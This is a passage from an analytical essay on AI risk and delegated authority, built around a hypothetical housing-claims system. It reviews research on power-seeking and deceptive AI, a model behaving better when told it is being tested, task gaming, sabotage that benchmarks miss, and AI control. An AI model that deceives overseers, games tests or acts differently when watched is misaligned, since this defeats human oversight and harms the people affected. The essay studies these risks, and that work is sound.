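The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering hard science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training goals. The researchers also trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

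Errors became more incoherent in every setting as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but the errors in the longer attempts were more incoherent.

The effect of model size was less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were slightly less consistent, though the results were very noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

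In a summary for a wider audience, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This is the fourth case in the table, a well-intentioned system with authority over something dangerous.

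RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often or how badly a model fails. A model with very little variance and even less bias would count as extremely incoherent even though it rarely made mistakes. He also thinks the results on model size, if anything, suggest that larger models are more coherent. A reply from the paper's side conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what the experiments measured, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment.

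Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, agreed that the relationship with model size is complex but called the result on task length extremely robust. He also responded to the complaint that the work ignores deceptive systems. A deceptive system would show up as bias, he said, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that people did not want.

That reply is only partly convincing. In the coding example, the incoherence for a single test always equals the share of runs that pass it. It would be 0.8 whether the six failed runs were unrelated mistakes or the same act of sabotage each time. A system that acted on a bad goal in every run would register as bias, but one that did so occasionally would register mostly as variance. The benchmark would not detect a system that acted on the goal only in situations the benchmark did not contain.

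The result on task length may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This explanation seems to fit multiple-choice questions better than the software repairs, where longer attempts were also less consistent.

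Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their experiments, which used tasks with clear right answers and models that they believe had not been trained towards badly chosen targets. They expect that if developers do train a model towards the wrong target, the resulting bias will dominate as the model improves, because its other errors will shrink and the bias will not. An example would be a claims system trained with rewards for closing cases. The experiments also used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones are now in use.

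The experiments therefore do not show that goal-directed danger is small, but they give some reason to expect inconsistency in long tasks, which organisations increasingly hand over to AI. Averaging several answers to the same question can partly remedy this inconsistency. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so the average of four answers had a quarter of the variance of a single answer, but bias did not change.

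In its second year, when the system only proposes decisions, a benefits office could run every claim five times and send an officer the claims on which the runs disagree. Five runs that all misread the new form would agree, so the officer would not see those claims. Once the system pays and refuses claims by itself, repeated runs help less, because correct results from the other runs cannot undo the harm to a family that has already lost its flat over a wrong refusal.

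### Passive damage and active resistance

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a reason not to treat the third and fourth cases as similar. A plane crash or nuclear meltdown does terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it "isn't trying to not get cleaned up". A capable system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it. Systems that do not seek power may also cause a lot of harm, he argues, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they will not fight to keep that power. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it became existential. On this view, talk of delegation makes a system that actively opposes people sound like one that has merely malfunctioned.

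Bad aims do weaken the usual remedies. An office can take authority back from a system that misreads forms, but a system that seeks power may have copied itself elsewhere by then. Training can also seem to have corrected a system when it has not. Carlsmith notes that penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies that people would detect.

A system that doesn't seek more power can only do as much harm as its existing power allows, but this is not very reassuring if that power is already large. For example, a system that decides every housing claim in a country could make thousands of families homeless. Such a system may also be hard to correct even if it doesn't resist. If the housing office has dismissed the officers who knew how to decide claims, it may be unable to take the work back.

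Limits on authority also help protect against systems with bad aims, at least up to a point. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes an AI system's aims, from option control, which shapes what it can do. He thinks writers on alignment have focused too much on the extremes, where a system is either trustworthy with any amount of power or safe however bad its aims are. Societies similarly prevent crime both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

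One of his examples is an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. Let p be her chance of success, S the value of success to her, F the value of getting caught, N the value of staying honest, and I the strength of her scruples about the act itself. She steals if

p·S + (1 − p)·F − I > N.

Suppose an employee is deciding whether to steal from her company. Stealing successfully is worth 100 to her, getting caught is worth −50, and staying honest is worth 20. If she has a 60 per cent chance of success and no scruples, stealing has an expected value of 60 − 20 = 40, which is more than 20, so she steals. Scruples that reduced this value by 30 would bring it down to 10 and keep her honest. Requiring a second signature on every payment would have the same effect, even if she had no scruples, if it cut her chance of success to 40 per cent. Giving an AI system more authority can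 work like removing the second signature, since it raises the chance that a bad plan will succeed.

If her chance of success were 99 per cent, stealing would be worth 98.5, and scruples of 30 would no longer stop her. Carlsmith argues that much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes a system in this position, so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many ways. Option control has already failed against such a system, so the outcome depends entirely on its aims. He finds this scenario disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities rise extremely fast, but far from certain, because other AI systems would exist by then and people could use them to guard against such a system. He thinks it will be harder to avoid a situation in which many AI systems, together or separately, could disempower humanity if they chose to.

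How much a good record shows also depends on whether the system has malicious aims. Suppose the office's system has decided claims well for three years, and the head of the office wants to let it handle evictions. If the system is well meant but sometimes wrong, its record is useful evidence, at least for claims like those it has already handled. If it has aims of its own and would gain from more authority, it would have behaved well anyway. Because the record would be the same in both cases, the head of the office would need to know something about how the system reaches its decisions to tell them apart.

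## How do AI risk reports use the distinction?

Governments, AI companies and researchers use lists of risks to decide what to test for and what to regulate. A danger that falls between headings is easier to neglect than one with its own heading, which tends to get a chapter and a set of tests. The housing office whose system misreads a new form is a useful test case for such lists because nobody involved has bad aims.

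### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report. Its 96 contributors included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations.

Active loss of control happens when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Passive loss of control happens when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee meaningfully. It can also happen when people trust a system so much that they stop overseeing it and nobody requires them to continue. Bengio bases this partly on research into automation bias, and adds that competition can push companies and governments to delegate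 more than they otherwise would.

The terms "active" and "passive" loss of control describe how a system behaves towards the people overseeing it, not whether its aims are good. A saboteur who orders a capable system to resist shutdown causes an active loss of control, even though the system does what he wants. An office that never reads refusals can lose control passively to a system that has learned to close cases quickly, as long as the system does not resist correction. So misuse can cause active loss, and misalignment can cause either kind.

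The report's definitions do not fit passive loss of control well. Control is the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways, and people have lost it when they have no clear way to get it back. By these definitions, the officers with their batches of two hundred still have control, because they can overrule the system, even though they have stopped using that control. The office loses control later, when the officers who knew how to decide claims have left and switching the system off would mean that nobody gets paid. Passive loss is probably best treated as this whole process, since people lose skills they do not use, but then the office did not lose control on any particular day.

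Most of the chapter concerns active scenarios because more people discuss them. Bengio notes that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study", and that writers had described only in general terms how either kind could lead to catastrophe. The chapter is listed under malfunctions, which is odd because the danger can arise while the software works as designed.

### What the second edition left out

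The second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), limits its section on loss of control to the active kind. A footnote describes passive loss as the result of over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions, and points to a section on human autonomy that partly discusses similar scenarios. The footnote leaves out the other half of the original definition, systems that are too opaque or too fast to oversee, which was the half Wiener had worried about.

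The autonomy section is mainly about how AI affects the people who use it. It covers critical thinking, emotional dependence on chatbots, mental health and the quality of information. Some of this bears on delegation. In one study, clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI support after working with it for a few months, which suggests that an organisation may find it harder than expected to take a task back. The section mentions institutions' decisions about people only in passing, though these can affect people who have never used an AI system, such as a woman whose housing claim the office's system has refused. It also describes as highly speculative the idea that weaker decision-making skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors.

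The second edition's definition of loss of control suits the passive kind better than the first edition's did. It covers situations in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Regaining control could well be extremely costly for an office that has dismissed its experienced officers, but the footnote excludes that case.

According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires AI systems that can undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. On the ability to undermine control, they wrote that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" because agents consistently failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. At the time, the best coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour.

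That assessment is out of date. METR's November 2026 update reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its new, harder tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's horizon requires success only half the time, but agents that can finish tasks that long no longer fit the February description.

Whether a system can operate autonomously for long periods hardly matters for passive loss. The office's system may take a second on each claim and retain nothing afterwards, but it still determines who can pay the rent. It could have done so with the technology of ten years ago.

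Delegation reappears in the second edition under the third condition, the deployment environment, which Bengio and colleagues divide into criticality (how important the affected processes are), access and permissions. An assessor using these factors would flag the office's system in its final year, when it pays and refuses claims by itself. The assessor would be less likely to flag the first year's ranking, which would score low on access and permissions although it already steered the officers' attention. The system's settings would not show how the officers use the list, so the assessor would have to ask them.

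Stix and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, also emphasise a system's surroundings. They analyse loss of control through deployment context, permissions and affordances, meaning the actions that a system's tools and connections make possible. They focus on these rather than on a model's abilities and tendencies because researchers still understand abilities and tendencies poorly. They also grade loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to end. Neither scale refers to motives, so both apply to mistaken systems as well as scheming ones.

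### Sorting by cause or by blame

Other schemes have no category for passive loss, and they classify the misread form differently depending on what their designers wanted to know.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The misread form looks like an organisational risk, the category for accidents that arise from human error and complex systems. But if the office stopped reading files because a neighbouring authority had halved its staff that way and the ministry wanted the same savings, the case belongs at least partly under the AI race, which includes competition that drives people to cede control to AI systems. The claimant suffers the same harm in both versions, but the remedy differs because better procedures inside one office will not relieve the pressure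 from outside.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. If the ministry planned a large reform and the system turned out to be harmful by mistake, they call the case "worse than expected". If a vendor, a ministry and forty offices each supplied part of the arrangement and none of them was clearly answerable for it, the case is diffusion of responsibility. If the ministry learned of the errors but kept the system running because it was cheap, the case is wilful indifference. The active and passive labels don't cover this last case, which is a serious omission because people can understand what a system is doing to others and still leave it in charge.

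Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) divides risks into four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A system is misaligned if it knowingly does something its developer did not intend, and makes a mistake if it causes harm without realising it. This is close to the difference between the system that refuses complicated claims to close them quickly and the one that misreads a form. Structural risks arise from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

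Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and introducing it gradually, to deal with most mistakes. This is reasonable for a developer, who can run such tests, but less reassuring once an office has given a system so much authority that nobody would notice its mistakes, because safety engineering relies on people finding and reporting errors.

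### Control as getting what one wants

All these schemes treat control mainly as something people have over an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that writers on the subject rarely say what control is before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a ministry that could switch off its claims system at any moment could still lack control if it were unable to get housing support to the people entitled to it.

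On this account, staying in control takes four things:

- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

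The misread form is a failure of sensing. The ministry still wants to pay the right people and could correct the software, but the monthly sample is too small to show that the software is refusing one kind of family. When the factory closes, the problem is more likely a lack of requisite variety, because the three remaining officers cannot handle two thousand unusual claims by hand, even if they know the system is getting them wrong.

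Chin and colleagues conclude that disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI system gains it and the AI involved is far below superintelligence. They also treat control as a matter of degree that depends on whose control is meant, so a vendor may control a system while the office that bought it does not.

The drawback of this definition is that it also covers losses of control that AI didn't cause. A flood in the records room, for example, would also reduce the office's control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed. Anyone who uses the definition to measure AI risk must also show how much of the loss is due to AI, perhaps with the authority test from the previous section.

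| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the misread form belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio (first edition) | Malicious use, malfunctions, effects on society | Reliability, or passive loss of control if oversight has lapsed |
| Bengio and colleagues (second edition) | The same three groups | Reliability, and partly human autonomy |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Type of cause | Organisational risks, or the AI race |
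| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable | Three possible types, depending on who knew what |
| Google DeepMind | Source of the harm | Mistakes, or structural risks |
| Apollo Research | Severity and persistence | Depends on how many families suffer, and for how long |
| Chin and colleagues | Which part of control fails | Sensing |

Companies' own safety policies mostly follow the active tradition. Chin and colleagues report that xAI names loss of control as one of its two main categories of risk and measures tendencies in its models that might make it worse, such as deception and sycophancy. A separate proposal lists seven warning signs, including scheming, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. All seven concern how a model behaves, and none would change if the model's users stopped reading its output. Meta's policy comes somewhat closer to the passive kind because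 it considers how the company could fail to understand and oversee its systems, but its examples are also abilities of the model, such as recognising when someone is monitoring it.

### Nineteen studies of one kind of loss

The choice of definition matters most when someone collects the evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible".

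The researchers first listed eight properties that earlier writers had considered necessary for AI systems to escape human control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system is scored), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. For each, three of the researchers independently judged whether the study measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole of that thing, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They rated the study on each question as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient.

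One insufficient score made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, mostly cautionary scores made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way the evidence pointed, and mostly reasonable scores made it highly plausible or highly implausible. For example, one study of replication received one reasonable and two cautionary scores and found signs of the ability, so its evidence made the ability weakly plausible. Another study had the same scores but found that models fell short, so its evidence made the ability weakly implausible. The two studies conflicted, and the researchers rated autonomous replication as speculative.

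Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, and kept its rating even under stricter scoring. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. "Weakly plausible" therefore describes the quality of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues state that it is not a probability that the danger will occur.

The remaining property, situational awareness, shows how quickly such a review becomes outdated. Uuk and colleagues rated it weakly implausible based on models available up to mid-2025. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests, which is one form of situational awareness. It was also the only property whose rating changed direction when Uuk and colleagues scored the studies more generously.

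Uuk and colleagues limit their review to systems that unexpectedly seek power and resist correction, because they consider such systems the hardest to recover from. The most important part of the review for delegated authority is its exclusion of both passive loss and "delegated control", in which a system acts on what it believes people would approve of without waiting for commands. Uuk and colleagues still accept that handing all decisions to AI systems would itself amount to losing control.

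This is a defensible way to keep a review manageable, and the paper states the limits openly. But if someone quotes the conclusion without those limits, a regulator may read that loss of control is weakly plausible and assume this covers every way of losing control. Nobody has carried out an equivalent review of passive loss of control. The housing office's system could refuse thousands of valid claims with a little agency and none of the other seven properties, and in its second year it could do so with none of the eight.

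A review of passive loss would need different evidence, such as what share of decisions people really examine, how often they catch errors planted to test them, and how long an organisation would need to take the work back. This evidence should be easier to get in one respect. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, since a responsible experimenter cannot let a model escape to see whether it can. Studying how officials handle a claims system does not pose this problem, because they are already using it. However, organisations would have to open their files to researchers, and many would have reasons to refuse.

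### What 272 experts thought

Surveys of expert opinion have the same problem with categories. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

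The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once for a future in which organisations and governments carry on as now, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations" (sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks).

Four of the 24 risks bear directly on the difference between aims and authority:

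| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Average chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 125 | 9% |
| Loss of human agency, including delegation of key decisions | 127 | Between 5% and 10% |
| Lack of transparency (opacity) | 163 | Between 5% and 10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness (unreliability) | 127 | Between 5% and 10% |

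The ranges follow because every risk stayed above 5 per cent and only five others stayed above 10. Without new mitigations, the figure for conflicting goals was about 17 per cent. None of the four was among the five most severe risks in that scenario, which included weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and competition between developers. With mitigations in place, the experts therefore saw no large difference in risk between AI with bad goals and people giving up decisions.

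The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison. Panel members were specialists in AI risk, many of them self-selected, and they had no track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments whose estimates of catastrophe from AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, though these used a threshold of 800 million deaths rather than one million. Even the comparison is rough, because experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the panel differed somewhat from risk to risk.

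Some evidence suggests that the severity scale undercounts harm from delegation. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but only about twentieth on the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing concerns the scale did not capture, or may have found risks outside their own field more striking. They also acknowledge that people can picture a catastrophe more easily for a security threat than for a gradual social change. For example, it is hard to say how many bad decisions by housing offices would be as grave as a million deaths from an engineered virus.

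The list of risks may also have affected the results. An expert worried about the misread form could file it under overreliance, loss of human agency, opacity or unreliability. If 40 experts shared that worry and spread their choices evenly over the four labels, each label would get only ten more mentions, and the worry would look minor beside a risk with a single obvious name. Each expert had three choices, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

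Some experts discussed delegation directly in their written comments. One chose loss of human agency as a top concern because it would be "highly neglected" while there was still time to act. This expert feared that society would come to depend on many interacting AI agents that nobody could simply turn off. Another put the chance of catastrophe from this risk at 10 per cent, or 5 per cent with mitigations, arguing that cheap safeguards seldom address gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society.

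These experts also disagreed about who should prevent it. The one who gave the figures held users primarily responsible, since they choose what to delegate. Another held the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible, since their designs determine how much say people keep. The first view fits a housing office that bought a ranking tool and stopped reading the files, but it is hard to apply to the claimants, who had no say in what the office delegated.

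### What European rules ask developers to assess

The EU's approach focuses largely on developers. Its AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice published in 2025 describes how they can comply. Uuk and colleagues explain that loss of control is one of four systemic risks that developers following the Code must assess and mitigate. The others are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

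The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes it mentions are mostly features of the model, such as misalignment, self-replication and evading oversight. They do not include passive loss by name, though it would arguably count once an organisation depended on a model so heavily that it could no longer change or stop it. The definition would seem to exclude the case of an office that could stop its system at any time but never looks at what the system does.

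The Code also calls for developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four, so a company could choose to include passive loss, but it would have trouble assessing that risk. A developer can test a model for deception before release, but it cannot see how many files the staff of a housing office read, and one office may supervise the model closely while another doesn't supervise it at all.

Other parts of the AI Act classify systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits as high-risk, and require human oversight of them. European law therefore expects developers to assess the risk that a model escapes its overseers, but leaves much of the responsibility for overseers who stop checking a benefits claims system to its supplier and the office that uses it.

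## Why does it matter that a system's reasoning is poorly understood?

An office that oversees a claims system has to notice when the system is wrong and respond. Both are harder when the office doesn't understand the system's reasoning. The damage comes from mistakes that nobody can foresee, recognise, challenge or repair. If the system never made a mistake, the office would lose little by not understanding it, apart from the ability to explain decisions to claimants.

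### How a hidden mistake lasts

A system can pass its tests by relying on a cue that stops working once people act on it. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than the general population. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they received extra treatment. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have withheld that treatment from people who badly needed it.

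More testing on similar records would not have revealed the danger, because asthmatic patients survived more often in those records too. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could read and change.

A claims system could pick up a similar cue. Suppose a housing charity checks its clients' papers before it helps them apply, so nearly all the claims that arrive with its letterhead are valid. A system that learns to rely on the letterhead will score well on old claims. When the charity closes, the same families apply without the letterhead, and the system refuses some of them it would have paid a month earlier. An officer who knew the system relied on the letterhead would have expected trouble as soon as she heard about the closure.

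An AI agent may change its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of its attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so the exact figures may not hold up. If the pattern does, test results that a supplier reports honestly could still mislead the office that buys the system.

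*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that cheating on complex work has become much rarer in the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This helps the buyer only if the models behave as well when nothing suggests they are being tested.

When an AI system decides claims, a mistaken refusal letter has the same layout and confident wording as a correct one, so an officer can find the mistake only by working through the claim again. Suppose the system misjudges one kind of family, which accounts for one claim in 200, and an officer rechecks a random sample of 100 claims a month. The chance that her sample contains no such family is about 61 per cent (0.995 to the power of 100). If the sample does contain one and she catches the error, she may well take it for an isolated slip. If she could see the reason for the refusal, she could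 tell from that one case that the system was treating every such family in the same way.

The claimant might notice sooner, since she knows her own circumstances. But nobody can appeal effectively against a decision without knowing its basis. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges this, although it is sceptical of most complaints about opaque algorithms. One of its examples shows how much a stated reason can help. Passport software in New Zealand rejected an Asian man's photograph and gave the reason that his eyes were closed, but he could see that they were open. A woman who is told only that she "does not meet the criteria" for housing support has nothing comparable to point to. If she doesn't appeal, the office also misses a warning, because appeals are one of the main ways it learns about its errors.

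An office that knows it has a problem may still be unable to find the fault. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) discusses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a false signal about the plane's angle, the system pushed the nose down. An engineer trying to prevent the next crash needs to know that the design let a single faulty sensor have that effect. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it would not help her.

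Investigators could trace the fault to that design because engineers had specified it, but nobody specifies the corresponding details of a trained model. *Why do models task game* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Researchers gave AI models, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro, realistic programming jobs, such as making a dashboard's charts appear in under 150 milliseconds, and studied why the models gamed such targets. Bad behaviour on one task tended to go with bad behaviour on others. That might reflect a general propensity to bluff, or a different common cause such as the developer's priorities. A developer would need to know which, because the two require different fixes.

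An office that cannot explain a fault in its AI system can add a rule for the families it knows are affected, ask the supplier to retrain the system without knowing whether that will fix the fault, or stop using the system. Adding a rule is often the cheapest option, but it doesn't change how the system treats other unusual families.

### One mistake in a thousand offices

These problems are more serious when many offices use the same system, because it can make the same mistake in all of them at once. This is called a correlated error.

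Suppose a new kind of case arrives once in each of 1,000 offices. If a different officer decides each case, with an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging it, they will make about 50 errors in total, give or take 7. If all the offices instead use one model with a 3 per cent chance of misjudging this kind of case, the expected number of errors falls to 30, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

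| | 1,000 independent officers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 50 | 30 |
| Standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) | 7 | 171 |
| Chance of no errors | Practically zero | 97% |
| Chance of more than 100 errors | Less than one in 100 million | 3% |

The 3 per cent is the chance, before anyone has looked, that the model has a gap at this place, not the share of claims that the model gets wrong. An accuracy score from old claims is of very little use in estimating that chance.

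Both columns simplify. Officers read the same guidance and attend the same training, so their errors are not really independent. If ρ is the correlation between any two deciders' errors, n the number of deciders and p each one's chance of error, then

variance = n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ].

The standard deviation is the square root of this. When ρ is 0, the standard deviation for the officers is 7. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to 49, so badly written guidance can do some of the same damage as a shared model. The model may also answer differently from one run to the next, in which case some offices would avoid the error. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, errors scattered across offices come from variance, and errors repeated in every office come from bias.

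The model is the better choice if only the average matters, but the spread also matters when a thousand simultaneous errors do more than twenty times the harm of fifty. A city may be able to shelter a few families who have wrongly lost support and hear their appeals within a month, but its shelters and appeals panel can't handle a thousand families at once.

Shared errors are also harder to discover. If 50 of 1,000 officers misjudge a case that the rest get right, a lawyer who works in two towns may notice the disagreement. There is no disagreement to notice when every office gives the same wrong answer, and the consistency may even look reassuring.

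On the other hand, one correction can fix a mistake in all thousand offices overnight, whereas retraining a thousand officers takes far longer. The harm from a shared mistake therefore depends heavily on how soon someone finds it. If each office sees one such case a week, a fault fixed after a week causes 1,000 wrong decisions, while one that lasts six months causes 26,000. A shared system that people understand well could easily be safer than the officers it replaces, because its faults would be short-lived.

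Zerilli and colleagues are unconvinced by the worry that one algorithm can make decisions affecting millions of people. Some office-holders affect millions too, and a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country. They argue that decisions with greater reach have higher stakes, which justify stricter standards for a person as much as for a machine. For such decisions, they would require regular independent reviews of the decider's performance, as well as certification beforehand.

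This principle is sensible, but it supports the worry about shared models more than it answers it. An office is likely to check a claims system about as closely as it checks a junior officer, because each claim is small. But if the same model decides claims in a thousand offices, the way it interprets a new form has a reach closer to that of a court ruling. A supreme court also hears both sides first and publishes its reasons, so lawyers can identify a bad argument even when they cannot overturn the result.

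### Are people any easier to understand?

The main objection to all this is that people are opaque as well. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to complain.

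Zerilli and colleagues have plenty of evidence for the first premise of their argument. A bank employee may decide about a loan largely in the first few seconds, based on whether she likes the applicant, and then give respectable reasons. People are often wrong about their own motives. Prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, and a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to justify it. Appeal courts rarely reopen a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest. A judge may list the factors behind a sentence, but nobody can observe how the judge's brain weighed them.

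People may object less to opaque reasoning in humans than in algorithms because they do not notice it in humans. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand explanations for algorithms' decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Even a worthless explanation can satisfy people. In a classic experiment that Zerilli and colleagues recount, people trying to jump a queue for a photocopier succeeded more often when they added "because I have to make copies", which gave no reason to let them go first, since everyone in the queue had to make copies.

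Zerilli and colleagues think institutions that use AI systems can still give the kind of reasons people give, without anyone tracing the systems' inner workings. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night. They object to rules that ask for much more. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords considered it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Such a rule could keep the most accurate systems out of the fields where they would help most, and leave the decisions there to less accurate people.

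Medicine provides a second version of the objection. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it works. Relying on an explanation has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

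The philosopher Alex John London concluded in 2019 that careful testing matters more than explanation where people understand the underlying causes poorly. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this view reliabilism and says it rests on the principle that people should judge medical AI by the same standards of evidence as other treatments. On this view, the pneumonia model was sound as a prediction of who dies under ordinary hospital care, but using it to decide who needs that care would have been a mistake. Just as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, they could approve AI systems for particular tasks, after trials comparing the systems with what doctors do now.

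This is a strong argument against requiring a full explanation of every system, but a weaker argument that opacity is harmless, because equally opaque decision-makers can carry very different risks. Offices know from long experience roughly what mistakes tired, hurried or prejudiced officers make. An AI system can fail in ways that few supervisors would think to check for in an officer, such as mistaking open eyes for closed ones. Human errors also vary more. A claimant who meets a prejudiced officer in one town may meet a fair one in the next, even if the appeals system is as weak as Zerilli and colleagues believe, whereas a model shared by both towns would give her the same answer in each.

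Zerilli and colleagues could reply that a machine's odd mistakes are easier to correct than a person's prejudices. A developer can add more Asian faces to the training data, while a person's lifelong racism may persist despite any amount of evidence. They are probably right about known faults. People learned of the passport software's fault because it gave a reason that its victim could see was false.

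The comparison with drugs is also weak, for a different reason. Aspirin is the same compound wherever it is sold, and changes in the law don't alter its effect on the body. A claims system's record is evidence only about the conditions in which it was compiled, and those change whenever parliament redefines a household or the supplier installs a new version of the model. Reliabilists answer that the office should approve the system only for tasks like those in its trials and keep testing it. But if a local factory closes and its former workers apply, the task may differ from those in the trials even though it is still described as deciding housing claims. To recognise the difference, the office would have to know which features of the old claims the system relied on, and the system's opacity hides this. Continued testing will reveal the change eventually, but perhaps only after several months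 of wrong refusals.

A drug also does not decide who takes it, whereas an AI system can be allowed to make decisions about patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. An unexplained warning on a scan may be acceptable if a doctor can look at the scan herself. The same software would need much better justification if it sent patients home on its own.

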